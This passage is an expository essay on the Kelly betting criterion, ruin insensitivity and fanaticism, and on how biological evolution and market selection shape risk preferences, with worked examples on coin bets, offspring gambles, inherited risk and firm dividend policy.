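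*On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* concludes that the log strategy may need a great many plays to pull ahead when the bets are risky, as many business ventures are, but that a moderate number can be enough when risk is low.

Restating the theorem in terms of averages requires care. Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) proved in *Optimal strategies for repeated games* that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's never exceeds 1, but it equals 1 for many rivals. With the 60% coin, the expected ratio for the agent that stakes everything is 0.6 × (2/1.2) + 0.4 × 0 = 1 after one round. It remains 1 after any number of rounds, even though this agent is almost certainly broke after many. By contrast, the expected ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to a rival's is above 1 whenever the two bet differently.

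### Which disposition goes broke

An agent with linear utility and no limit on its winnings will stake everything in every round. In the last round, staking a fraction f of its wealth w gives expected wealth of w(1 + 0.2f), which is highest when f is 1. Each dollar it holds before that round is therefore worth an expected $1.20, so it also maximizes its expected wealth in the round before by staking everything, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

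This agent goes bankrupt because its linear utility makes it want the largest possible stake, and because it treats ruin as only finitely bad, so it will accept a 40% chance of losing everything for a 60% chance of doubling its money.

The square-root agent also assigns a finite disutility to ruin, but it stakes only about 38% of its wealth each round, so it survives. Its median wealth after 100 rounds is 1.1 times its starting wealth, compared with 7.5 times for the Kelly bettor, so its share of the total wealth shrinks.

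An agent that values money linearly but never risks ruin will bet all but one cent each time. After its first loss it keeps that cent forever, because betting it would risk ruin. It would still count as an agent with money, but its wealth would be negligible. Linear utility alone is therefore enough to make an agent fall hopelessly behind, but the agent goes completely broke only if it is also willing to risk ruin.

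None of this counts against ruin insensitivity. The linear agent minds losing everything but risks it anyway. A fund manager whose utility is logarithmic in the size of the fund could be ruin-insensitive, in that she doesn't care whether she or a successor runs it. She would still stake 20%, and the fund would grow as fast as any other.

The coin doesn't test fanaticism either, because fanaticism concerns tiny probabilities and the coin has a 60% chance of winning. If each agent has $100 and is offered a single flip, the logarithmic agent stakes $20 and the exponential agent stakes $20.27. Their bets are nearly identical, even though the logarithmic agent is fanatical short of ruin and the exponential agent isn't fanatical about gains at all.

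Even if staking everything 100 times amounts to a longshot that only a fanatical agent would take, not every fanatical agent would take it. The square-root agent is fanatical, but it would rather not bet at all than follow that plan. If its starting utility is 1, the plan's expected utility is less than one ten-millionth. It would accept the same tiny chance of a much larger prize, but a coin paying even money doesn't offer one. So if every agent that stakes everything went bankrupt, some fanatics would still remain.

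### How little a Kelly bettor spends on longshots

The Kelly stake, p − (1 − p)/b, is always less than p because (1 − p)/b is positive. If the chance of winning is one in a million, the agent stakes less than a millionth of its wealth, however large the prize. An agent with $100 would stake less than a hundredth of a cent.

The logarithmic agent accepted far larger stakes in the test for fanaticism, where the tester fixed the stake. When it can choose its own stake, it can get nearly all the benefit of an enormous prize by staking very little. Doubling the stake at most doubles its wealth if it wins, which adds at most p × ln 2, or about 0.69p, to its expected utility. If it is already staking a fraction p of its wealth, the larger loss if it loses lowers its expected utility by slightly more than p, so doubling the stake isn't worthwhile.

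The same holds for betting on horses. Kelly shows that if the track takes no cut, the gambler should spread all his money over the horses in proportion to their chances of winning and ignore the posted odds. A horse with a one-in-a-million chance gets a millionth of his money even if it pays a trillion to one. *Conditional Rényi Divergences and Horse Betting* shows that an agent with linear utility bets everything on the horse with the largest product of chance and odds, which here would be that same horse.

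Györfi and Kevei analyse a game whose longshots give it an infinite average payoff. A player tosses a coin until the first tail. For each dollar invested, the game returns 50 cents if the tail comes on the first toss, $1 if it comes on the second, $2 if it comes on the third, and doubles the payoff for each further toss. A linear agent would invest everything, but its growth rate would be zero. The growth-maximising player invests 38.5% of its wealth each round and grows by about 11% a round. The longshots barely affect that stake, since removing every prize with a chance below one in a million changes it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, even though this makes the average payoff finite.

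So the agent whose wealth grows fastest is itself fanatical as long as it doesn't risk ruin, and its longshots cost it very little. If it bets a millionth of its wealth each time and loses 10,000 times in a row, it is only about 1% poorer.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, accepts the theorem that a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than a rival after enough rounds. But he rejects the conclusion some investors drew from it, that the rival would get higher expected utility by switching to the Kelly rule. He shows that agents whose utility is a power of wealth never would, however many rounds there are, and that the Kelly rule doesn't even become a good approximation to their best strategy.

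The square-root agent is one of these. On the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor has an 82% chance of being richer than the square-root agent after 100 rounds, and a 99.9% chance after 1,000. Yet by the square-root agent's utility function, its larger stakes give 1.6 times the expected utility of Kelly betting after 100 rounds, and 108 times after 1,000. The square-root agent becomes less likely to be ahead as the rounds continue, but the extra money it has when it is ahead grows fast enough to more than make up for this.

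Thorp, a mathematician who used the Kelly rule in blackjack and investing, "heartily" agrees with Samuelson here. He defends the rule by arguing that growth is a sensible goal for most institutional portfolio managers, and for wealthy families who spend only a small part of what they have. Investors with other goals should use another rule.

Samuelson also complained that choosing whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can produce circular preferences. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. The first has a 3 on every face, the second has four 4s and two 1s, and the third has two 5s and four 2s. The second usually beats the first, the third usually beats the second, and the first usually beats the third. Thorp replies that this can't happen when each preferred option is almost certain to beat the alternative. If A has a 99% chance of beating B and B has a 99% chance of beating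 C, then A has at least a 98% chance of beating C.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, also concedes the theoretical points and shows how badly a Kelly bettor can do. He simulated 1,000 investors who each started with $1,000 and made 700 bets with an average gain of 14 cents per dollar staked. Their median final wealth was $17,269, and 166 finished with more than 100 times their starting wealth. But 130 did not finish ahead, and the worst result was $18. Investors who staked half as much had a median of $8,043 and a worst result of $145.

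Samuelson's objection applies to anyone who makes growth the standard of rationality, as Peters and Gell-Mann do. It is much weaker against a prediction about which agents will be common. If survival depends on wealth in a typical history, the Kelly bettor will outlast the square-root agent or become far richer, however each values the outcome.

### A limit on total winnings

A risk-neutral agent stakes everything in every round only if there is no limit to what it can win. Elm Wealth's *Lessons from Betting on a Biased Coin* (2016) describes an experiment that capped payouts. The experimenters gave 61 people, mostly finance students and young professionals, $25 each and half an hour, enough for about 300 flips, to bet on a coin with a 60% chance of heads. They capped each player's payout at $250 but revealed the exact cap only when a bet could take the player to it.

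*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game* gives the best plan for a risk-neutral player who knows the limit from the start. That plan earns $246.61 on average, compared with roughly $240 for a modified Kelly strategy. The calculation works backwards from the last flip to find the best bet for each level of wealth and number of flips remaining.

With one flip left, the player should stake all $25, since this gives an average of $30 and the Kelly stake gives only $26. With 300 flips left, staking everything on the next flip would be worth at most $150, because the player would have a 40% chance of ending with nothing and could never end with more than $250. Betting carefully instead would be worth nearly $247.

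The best opening bet therefore shrinks as the game gets longer. To the nearest dollar, it is $25 with three flips left, $14 with ten, $6 with fifty and $3 with 150. The Kelly bettor opens with $5 in every case, so in a long game the risk-neutral player is more cautious. Its utility is still linear in every amount it can take home, but going broke early would now cost it a nearly certain $250.

The limit also makes the coin's exact bias irrelevant to the best plan for this game, according to Michael James on Money's *Investing Lessons from Gambling on Coin Flips* (2016). Breiman proved something similar for a player who wants the best chance of reaching a target within a fixed number of favourable even-money bets. Suppose the player has $50, needs $100 and has three bets left. With the 60% coin, staking $50 at once succeeds 60% of the time. Staking $25 first, then whatever is needed to reach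 the target, succeeds 64.8% of the time. The second plan is better for any coin that wins more than half the time. The Kelly bettor can't succeed at all, because even three wins in a row would bring it only to $86.40. Breiman showed that this disadvantage disappears over a long series of bets, as the Kelly bettor's chance of reaching the target approaches the best possible.

The people in the experiment did much worse than either strategy. Only 21% reached the limit and 28% went bust, although staking a steady 10% to 20% would have reached the limit about 95% of the time. Going bust does not show that a player was risk-neutral. According to Elm Wealth, 18 of the 61 players staked everything on a single flip, quite a few thought they should raise their bets after losing, and 41 bet on tails at least once. A risk-neutral player who understood the game would have done none of these things early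 on, and would have opened with a bet of a few dollars.

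## Shared, independent and inherited risks in reproduction

When a single bettor reinvests their winnings, every win and loss multiplies the same pot of money. In a population, many individuals gamble at once, and their offspring add up to a total that the next generation's gambles then multiply. A type that gambles can therefore spread or disappear depending on whether its members win and lose together.

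### One gamble with two growth rates

Suppose individuals reproduce asexually, breed once and die, and their offspring behave as they did. Members of one type, the gamblers, each have 1 or 3 offspring with equal probability. Members of a safe type have 1.9 on average, because nine in ten have 2 offspring and the rest have 1. Both types start with the same large number of members.

If the risk is independent, each gambler flips its own coin. In a large population, almost exactly half the gamblers have 1 offspring and half have 3, so the number of gamblers doubles every generation, while the number of safe types is multiplied by 1.9. After 100 generations there are (2/1.9)^100, or about 169, gamblers for each member of the safe type.

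If the risk is shared, a single coin flip in each generation decides how many offspring every gambler has. After t generations with h good flips, the gambling type is 3^h times its original size. Its average logarithmic growth per generation is (h/t) × ln 3, which approaches ½ ln 3 as the share of good flips approaches one half. The type therefore typically multiplies by √3, or about 1.73, per generation. After 100 generations, it is typically about one ten-thousandth the size of the safe type.

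More generally, if an individual has x₁, x₂, … offspring with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the growth rates are

independent risk: ln(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …)

shared risk: p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …

The expected number of gamblers is the same whether the risk is shared or independent. Under shared risk, it is 169 times the number of the safe type after 100 generations, but the gamblers outnumber the safe type only if at least 59 of the 100 flips go well, which has a probability of about 4%.

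Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, derived which risk preferences selection favours. In a fixed environment, the type that maximises its expected number of offspring takes over. In a randomly changing one, the winning type is strictly less averse to independent risks than to shared ones. It may even choose a gamble that is worse for the individual, whatever the individual's attitude to risk. Suppose each member can either flip its own coin, for 1 offspring or an average of 2.5, or depend on one coin flipped for everyone, for 1 or 3. The common coin gives each individual better prospects, but members of the winning type prefer separate coins, because the type then multiplies by 1.75 per generation in the long run, compared with 1.73 under the common coin.

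Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a model by Curry in which the type that selection favours maximises its own offspring relative to the average of the rest of the population. Three offspring count for less when everyone else also has three, so an individual with these preferences cares how its own luck correlates with everyone else's.

Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997) suggested that this might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In a task that Robson and Robalino describe, subjects stacked up to 50 boxes and earned money for each box, unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack and left them with nothing. A risk-neutral person would stack 25. Subjects stacked 19.5 on average when playing alone, and slightly fewer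 when the same shot also decided the payoffs of 30 other people, even if their choice had no effect on the others. When the experimenters hung the subject's stack from the ceiling, so that the subject tended to win when the others lost, the extra caution disappeared.

The effect was statistically significant but small, roughly the size of the difference in risk aversion between men and women. Sharing a laser with 30 strangers also does not affect how fast anyone's type grows, so at most the subjects were following a habit that evolved in other circumstances.

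### Logarithmic utility under shared risk

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proved that under shared risk, a type that maximises the expected logarithm of its number of offspring will almost certainly displace any type that keeps making worse choices by that standard. The proof assumes that both types choose from the same gambles, that luck in one generation is independent of luck in the next, and that neither type ever has zero offspring.

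The logarithmic type's expected lead, measured in logs, grows in proportion to the number of generations T, while its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √T. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often a random quantity lands far from its average, so the chance of the rival keeping up falls to zero as T grows. In the offspring example, a logarithmic agent would choose the sure 1.9. Its expected lead over the gamblers is 9.3 after 100 generations, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and 925 after 10,000 generations, with a standard deviation of 55.

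*The origin of risk aversion* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) derives a similar contrast without assuming that individuals maximise anything. It extends Brennan and Lo's model of inherited behaviours and finds that risk aversion emerges when reproductive risk is shared, and risk neutrality when it is independent. The degree of risk aversion depends on the statistics of reproduction, so different environments produce different utility functions. MIT Sloan reports the intuition that independent risks are already hedged naturally.

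So shared risk counts against risk neutrality about offspring, and independent risk favours it. Neither result applies directly to resources, because an attitude to risk in resources depends on how resources turn into offspring. Robson and Robalino point out that, under independent risk, the function from resources to offspring serves as the utility function.

Suppose an individual's number of offspring is the square root of the units of food it finds. A fair coin flip between 1 and 9 units then produces 1 or 3 offspring. The flip yields 5 units on average, so a forager who is risk-neutral about food would prefer it to a sure 4.5 units. But the flip adds only as much to growth as a sure 4 units under independent risk, and a sure 3 units under shared risk, so choosing it over the sure 4.5 units reduces growth in both cases.

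Sinn's proof yields logarithmic utility for wealth because he assumes that the number of offspring is proportional to wealth. He thinks this assumption is appropriate for many species, but not at levels of wealth where fertility rather than food limits the number of offspring. At those levels, selection would favour even more risk aversion.

### The death of an individual and the extinction of its type

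Now suppose the gamblers have 0 or 4 offspring with equal chance, so the average is still 2. With independent risk, half of them have no offspring in each generation, but the type still doubles and outgrows the safe type as fast as before. With shared risk, the first bad flip wipes out the whole type, and the chance of surviving 100 generations is less than one in 10^30.

Even under independent risk, the type has a 54% chance of dying out if it starts from a single individual. With ten founders, the chance is about 0.2%.

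A type can also die out even if some individuals reproduce in every generation. Suppose one fair coin flip per generation determines whether everyone averages 0.5 or 1.7 offspring. The overall average is 1.1, so 1,000 individuals have an expected 13.8 million descendants after 100 generations. But one good and one bad generation together multiply the population by 0.85, so after 50 of each, fewer than one individual would be left. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, noticed that the expected population can grow without limit while extinction becomes almost certain. Keiding (1974), in *Extinction and exponential growth in random environments*, restates their point that a type is doomed if its expected log number of offspring is below zero, even if its expected number is above one.

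The reward needed to offset a risk of death differs greatly between independent and shared risks. If an individual can either have 1.9 offspring for certain or take a gamble with an independent chance r of dying childless, selection favours the gamble when survivors have more than 1.9/(1 − r) offspring. That threshold is 3.8 for a 50% chance of death and 190 for a 99% chance. Sinn argues that no growth rate is high enough to offset a chance of death shared by all members of a type, because a type that keeps running the risk will eventually disappear.

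Sinn's claim is about infinite time and can mislead over shorter periods. Suppose one type multiplies by 2 every generation but runs a one-in-a-million risk of extinction each time, while another multiplies by 1.9 without that risk. After 1,000 generations, the first type has a 99.9% chance of still existing. If it does, and nothing has limited population growth, it will be about 10^22 times as numerous as the other.

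*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models the risk of human extinction from advanced AI, applies the distinction between shared and independent risks to humanity. It suggests that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than of humanity's extinction because reproduction hedges only against individual deaths.

An individual can accept death in exchange for a finite benefit without being ruin-insensitive. If it dies before breeding, it leaves no offspring, so selection favors avoiding death even if survival has no value in itself. To test for ruin insensitivity, we have to hold the number of offspring fixed. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, note that living on after the end of fertility has no effect on the growth rate in their model, so growth is the same whether or not individuals mind dying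 once they have finished breeding.

Real parents and grandparents often help the young, so their deaths can leave them with fewer descendants. An aversion to death for its own sake may also be a convenient way to keep an animal alive while it can still breed. Sinn describes many human desires as similar surrogates for reproductive success. For example, people eat because they are hungry and avoid pain because it hurts. Selection could therefore produce creatures that value their own survival, even though survival without descendants does not help their type grow in number.

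### When shared risk costs nothing

The models so far count offspring once per generation. In *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, Robatto and Szentes (2017) let births and deaths happen continuously. They find that selection then favours the same attitude to independent risk and to shared variation in birth and death rates.

Robson and Samuelson show that this does not contradict Robson's result, because the two results compare the same gamble with different safe alternatives. A population that multiplies by 1 or 3 in a generation grows at a continuous rate of 0 or ln 3, which is about 1.10. The average rate is 0.55, and a population that grows steadily at that rate multiplies by 1.73 each generation, as the gamblers do under shared risk. So the gamblers keep up with a safe type that always gets the average rate, but fall behind one that always gets the average number of offspring.

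The more useful comparison depends on how the animals live. If extra food speeds up breeding and newborns can breed immediately, a gamble over food is a gamble over rates. If the young take years to mature, the delay acts much like the gap between generations in Robson's model, and shared risk usually becomes worse than independent risk again. But Robson and Samuelson find that rare shared changes in fertility raise growth if they affect the young and lower it if they affect the old. They suggest people might therefore seek shared risks to their income when young and avoid them later.

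Robatto and Szentes also make an exception for natural disasters, which kill many individuals at once. Interviewed in Becker's *How We Face Risk* (2017), Robatto contrasts earthquakes and floods with ordinary variation in food and water, and says that earlier work had considered only the disasters.

Robson and Robalino illustrate with numbers how much worse a shared disaster can be than independent risks. In their example, a catastrophe strikes everyone in 1% of years and only 3% survive. This raises an individual's yearly risk of death by just under one percentage point. If everyone ran that extra risk independently, growth would fall by about one point, but the shared catastrophe lowers it by about 3.5 points (0.01 × ln 0.03). They cite genetic evidence that something comparable happened to human ancestors a little under a million years ago, when the population fell from about 100,000 to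 about 1,000.

### Types with a mixture of attitudes

Under shared risk, a mixed type can outgrow both the gamblers and the safe type in the original example. If 19% of a type's members take the 1-or-3 gamble in each generation and the rest take the sure 1.9, the type multiplies by 1.73 after a bad flip and 2.11 after a good one, for a long-run growth factor of about 1.91 per generation. The mixed type would typically be 1.65 times as large as the safe type after 100 generations, and about 150 times as large after 1,000.

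Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, give a more dramatic example. Each individual can have one offspring for sure or join a shared gamble, in which all gamblers have 4 offspring or all have 0.25, with equal chance. If everyone makes the same choice, the population doesn't grow in the long run. If half gamble and half don't, the population multiplies by either 2.5 or 0.625 each generation, for a long-run average growth factor of 1.25.

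They prove that everyone should gamble if the sure option is no better than the gamble's harmonic mean, and that nobody should if it is at least as good as the gamble's ordinary average. In between, only some should. For the 1-or-3 gamble, these limits are 1.5 and 2. The ideal population therefore contains a range of attitudes to risk. Its boldest members are risk-neutral, and its most cautious members value a gamble at its harmonic mean, as an agent with the utility function u(x) = −1/x would.

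Heller and Nehama then simulated 10.7 million randomly generated choices to see how much growth different populations lose compared with the ideal one.

| Population | Loss of growth per generation |
|---|---|
| All always take the safe option | 29.8% |
| All risk-neutral | 7.7% |
| All with utility −1/x | 7.6% |
| All logarithmic | 2.1% |
| Evenly spread from risk-neutral to −1/x | 0.14% |

This is compatible with Sinn's proof. The logarithmic rule still identifies the fastest-growing type if we apply it to the type's total offspring and include mixtures among its options. But the members of that type need not have logarithmic utility themselves, and a few of them will be close to risk-neutral.

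The mixture works only if parents of each type have offspring of both types. In the model, all individuals have the same genes, which produce both bold and cautious individuals. If bold parents had only bold offspring, they would be the gamblers from the first example and would shrink relative to the rest. Brennan and Lo's model can produce a similar result without differences in attitude, because its individuals can inherit a tendency to choose at random.

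The evenly spread population is also divided on fanaticism. Half its members have utility functions between linear and logarithmic, which are unbounded above, so they are fanatical, at least when ruin isn't at stake. The other half have bounded utility from gains, so they aren't fanatical about gains. The simulation provides little evidence on whether this difference matters, because it drew the chance of success evenly between 0 and 1 and so rarely included a longshot.

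The theorem does apply to longshots, though. Suppose each member of a type can either have a sure 1.9 offspring or take a shared gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 offspring and otherwise none. By the same arithmetic as a Kelly stake, the type grows fastest if about 8 in every 10,000 members take the gamble. The type can benefit when a few members take a gamble that nearly always ends in their ruin, leaving them childless, but it would almost certainly die out if every member took it.

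### Inherited risk

In all these examples, each generation faces a new random draw. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (Heller and Robson, 2020) studies risks whose outcomes pass from parent to offspring. If a forager tries a new technique and it works well, her children may copy it and do well too.

Suppose each family of gamblers draws 1 or 3 offspring per member and keeps the result for ten generations before drawing again. A lucky family multiplies by 3^10 = 59,049, while an unlucky one stays the same size. The average is 29,525, or a growth factor of 2.80 per generation. The same gamble gave a factor of 2 when each individual drew independently and 1.73 when everyone shared one draw. Inheritance helps because lucky families make up a growing part of the population while their luck lasts.

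Heller and Robson work in continuous time, where independent and shared risk give the same growth rate. In their main example, an individual has a 10% chance of a birth rate of 5% a year and otherwise a birth rate of zero, and nobody dies. With independent or shared risk the population grows at the average rate of 0.5%. With inherited risk, growth depends on how often individuals redraw. Their formula gives these results:

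| Average time between redraws | Share of the population with the high rate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 0.52% |
| 10 years | 17% | 0.85% |
| 20 years | 32% | 1.6% |
| 100 years | 82% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 years | 98% | 4.9% |

They prove that the growth rate lies between the best birth rate and that rate minus the redraw rate, however unlikely the best outcome is. If individuals redraw once a century on average, the redraw rate is 1%. Cutting the chance of the high birth rate from 10% to one in a million then reduces growth only from 4.1% to 4.0%. This takes time to show, because the families with the high birth rate begin as a millionth of the population and need about 350 years to equal the rest in number.

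The difference from the other kinds of risk is enormous for longshots. Return to generations, and suppose an individual can have 1.9 offspring for sure or take a one-in-a-million chance of a larger number, with 1 offspring if it loses. For the gamblers to grow faster than the safe type, the prize has to exceed the following:

| Kind of risk | Offspring per winner |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a new draw every generation | about 900,000 |
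| Shared, with a new draw every generation | a number with about 279,000 digits |
| Inherited, with a new draw every 100 generations | about 2.2 |

This result comes closer than any earlier one to showing that selection favours fanaticism. If there is no limit to the birth rate, for any sure birth rate and any chance above zero, some finite prize makes a lineage that takes the gamble grow faster than one that takes the sure rate. This meets the definition of fanaticism if "better" means faster growth.

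However, inherited risk does not favour risk neutrality. If births are proportional to consumption, the fastest-growing type seeks risk, preferring a gamble to receiving its average payoff for certain. If each extra unit of consumption adds fewer births than the last, the fastest-growing type turns down most fair gambles but accepts a small chance of a large enough prize. Heller and Robson suggest that this could explain why otherwise risk-averse people buy lottery tickets.

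A real animal's birth rate has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 5% a year and individuals redraw once a century on average. The winning type would give up a sure birth rate of 3.9% for a one-in-a-million chance of 5%, but not a sure 4.5%, because a type that gave up 4.5% as well would grow more slowly. So selection under a ceiling favours taking longshots only when the sure option is low enough, which is weaker than fanaticism.

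### How finite populations limit the result

Heller and Robson's theorem assumes an infinite population, in which some families have the winning draw at any given time. If 10,000 individuals each redraw about once a century, there are about 100 redraws a year. The average wait for a one-in-a-million success is then 10,000 years, during which all the gamblers have the losing outcome.

Finite numbers matter even more if all members of a family share each new draw. Heller and Robson imagine families that either die out or quadruple in each period, with equal chance. An infinite population of such families doubles every period, although every family eventually disappears. With 1,000 families at the start, the expected population after 20 periods is about a million times its original size, but the chance that anyone is alive is only 0.1%.

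They also simulated less extreme risks in a population that started with 3,000 individuals in 300 families. Each family had an equal chance of a 0% or 2% birth rate, and the death rate was 1.4%. The theory for infinite populations predicts growth of 0.014% a year, whereas the population would shrink by 0.4% a year if everyone shared the same risk.

The result depended on how often individuals moved between families. In representative runs with little movement, a couple of lucky families came to contain most of the population. When their luck changed, it changed for nearly everyone, so the inherited risk in effect became a shared one. The population grew for a couple of thousand years, then shrank and died out. When individuals moved at least a quarter as often as families redrew their luck, no family held more than about 10% of the population, and growth stayed close to the prediction.

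The way individuals compete can also change which risk preferences evolve. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history* compares simulations in which the number of offspring is proportional to payoff with others in which only individuals above a cut-off reproduce, and finds qualitatively different results. If only the top tenth can reproduce, an individual that always performs slightly above average never reproduces, but a gambler sometimes does. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* also uses simulations, and finds that risky preferences become more common as more types compete in a finite population.

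Inheritance can favour longshots in finite populations as well. Stern (2010), in *Patrimony and the Evolution of Risk-Taking*, simulated competition between a risk-seeking and a risk-averse species until one went extinct. The gambles were fair, so they didn't change an individual's expected number of offspring. When offspring inherited none of their parents' gains or losses, selection favoured the risk-averse species. When offspring inherited even a small fraction, as human children inherit property, selection overwhelmingly favoured the species that took longshots, even if losses left 90% of individuals sterile.

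## Firms that go bankrupt and traders who lose their share

In economic selection arguments, money takes the place of offspring. A firm disappears when it runs out of money, and a trader loses influence when others hold nearly all of it. Milton Friedman expected the surviving firms to act as if they maximise profits. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) describes a market in which almost none of the survivors act this way.

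### A firm that lives off its reserve

In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm has a cash reserve. Its earnings have a steady average rate but fluctuate, so the firm loses money in some periods. The entrepreneur decides when to pay dividends and can't take them back. If the reserve reaches zero, the firm fails permanently. Dutta and Radner define profit as the expected sum of all dividends, with later dividends discounted at the market interest rate.

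Suppose the firm earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million, and the interest rate is 5%. Let V(y) be the expected discounted dividends of a firm with reserve y. A dollar paid out now is worth a dollar, while a dollar kept is worth V′(y), the amount by which it raises expected discounted dividends. The best policy is therefore to pay nothing while V′(y) is above 1 and to pay out every further dollar once V′(y) falls to 1.

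With these numbers, a dollar added to an almost empty reserve is worth about $8.10, because it may save the firm. When the reserve holds $2 million, an added dollar is worth $3.20, and at $8.4 million it is worth $1. The firm therefore builds its reserve up to $8.4 million and pays out everything above that.

This policy makes failure certain. The reserve never rises above $8.4 million, and from there a long enough run of losses will empty it. The chance of such a run in any one year is small, but it never shrinks, so sooner or later one comes. Dutta and Radner also give a formula for the average time this takes. For a firm that starts with a full reserve, it gives the following:

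| Interest rate | Largest reserve | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $15.2 million | about 4,000 years |
| 5% | $8.4 million | 121 years |
| 10% | $5.7 million | 28 years |

So "certain failure" may mean failure within a generation or long after anyone has stopped caring.

Compare a firm that pays a fixed dividend smaller than its average earnings. Its reserve tends to grow, and the larger the reserve gets, the less likely it is that losses will ever use it up. If m is average yearly earnings, w the yearly dividend, s the variance of earnings and y the starting reserve, the chance of surviving for ever is

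1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

| Policy, starting with $8.4 million | Chance of never failing | Expected discounted dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $500,000 a year | 88% | $9.4 million |
| Pay $800,000 a year | 57% | $13.4 million |
| Maximise profit | 0 | $20 million |

### Why investors fund the survivors

A productive enough firm can give up half its profit and still attract investors, even though Dutta and Radner's investors are risk-neutral and only want the best return. Firms differ in how productive they are, and the return investors can demand depends on the least productive firm that still gets funded. More productive firms can therefore give up some profit and still provide that return.

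Suppose a firm could return $1.50 in expected discounted dividends for each dollar invested, while investors can get only $1.20 elsewhere. The entrepreneur can promise investors four fifths of what a profit maximiser would pay out and leave the other fifth in the reserve instead of taking it as income. When the profit maximiser would have failed, this firm still has that money. It can then switch to a small fixed dividend and may last for ever.

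New firms don't change the outcome. If one profit maximiser and one firm paying $500,000 a year start up every year, each with $8.4 million, then after 1,000 years the number of profit maximisers in business will be steady at about 120. There will also be about 880 of the other firms that will never fail, and that number will still be growing.

The market would fund only profit maximisers if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. Dutta and Radner think such copying is unrealistic, and they show that any delay in it restores their result. They are less sure that the result holds when firms can be taken over, because a firm with growing cash reserves is an attractive target, and the threat of a takeover could keep entrepreneurs from saving enough for their firms to survive.

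The result also depends on what "profit" means. In Nelson and Winter's evolutionary models, profit is everything the firm earns, whether paid out or kept, and Dutta and Radner agree that a fully rational firm maximising profit in that sense would be selected. Even then, the economy may not look as if everyone maximised profit. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that grow by reinvesting their earnings. Only profit maximisers survive in any steady state of the model. But growth also changes prices, so the market may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

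### A finite price of ruin

The firm that fails is risk-neutral about dividends, but its risk neutrality doesn't cause the failure. The firm would also eventually fail if its owners had square-root utility for each year's dividends. They would still discount the future, and cash in the reserve would still earn nothing, so once the reserve was large enough they would pay themselves more than the firm earned, and the reserve would fall again.

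The profit maximiser is cautious with its reserve. If it holds $2 million, it accepts a double-or-nothing bet only if its chance of winning is at least 70%. Dutta and Radner point out that this caution comes entirely from the threat of bankruptcy. If the firm can choose among projects, it picks those with the highest average earnings per unit of variance when its reserve is nearly empty, as would a firm that cared only about survival. The profit maximiser picks the projects with the highest average earnings, whatever their variance, only when its reserve is full.

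The firm eventually goes bankrupt because its owners place only a finite value on avoiding ruin. Above $8.4 million, the safety gained by keeping another dollar in the firm is worth less to them than a dollar of dividends today, so they take the dividend. They do this repeatedly, and each decision is sensible by their own standard. The model involves no longshots, because earnings fluctuate only by ordinary amounts.

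People seem to give more weight to avoiding ruin than profit alone would justify. In *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, subjects withdrew money from a fluctuating reserve much like the one in the model. They moved quickly towards the most profitable policy when it also kept them in business, but when it didn't, they kept hoarding cash and earned less as a result. The experimenters designed the task so that ordinary risk aversion couldn't explain this.

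### Counting survivors and counting wealth

Unlike Dutta and Radner, who count only firms, Dutta and Sundaram (2001), in *Survival and the Art of Profit Maximization*, also count money, and they reach a different answer. Agents in their model meet at random and play a game whose outcome depends on their strategies and the wealth they bring. Some agents maximise their expected profit from each meeting, while others maximise their chance of avoiding bankruptcy in it. The two groups are otherwise identical, and everyone knows what counts as bankruptcy.

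In equilibrium, both groups persist. Survival maximisers always make up more than half of the population, and their share can be arbitrarily close to 100%. But profit maximisers always hold at least half of the wealth, and their share of it can also be arbitrarily close to 100%. If nine in ten agents are survival maximisers, the average profit maximiser must be at least nine times as rich as the average survival maximiser.

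These profit maximisers consider only the next meeting, while Dutta and Radner's consider every future dividend, so the two models test slightly different agents. Still, as with the 3-or-0.2 bet, cautious agents can outnumber the others even when the others control most of the resources.

### What decides which traders survive

Traders in a financial market usually lose money to others gradually rather than disappearing all at once. Blume and Easley coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets shift wealth towards rational decision-makers. In the version relevant here, wealth shifts towards the traders with the most accurate beliefs, and prices come to reflect those beliefs.

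Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a version of this for Pareto-optimal allocations, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Competition produces such allocations when markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim on every possible event. In these allocations, survival depends only on traders' patience and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk.

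Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, give a derivation for events that are independent from one period to the next. Each trader i maximises expected utility from consumption, multiplying utility t periods ahead by βᵢ^t, where the discount factor βᵢ is between 0 and 1. Let Pᵢ be the probability that the trader gave in advance to the events that have actually happened. In a Pareto-optimal allocation, shifting a little consumption from one trader to another can't produce a gain, so for any two traders

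uᵢ′(cᵢ) / uⱼ′(cⱼ) = K × (βⱼ/βᵢ)^t × (Pⱼ/Pᵢ)

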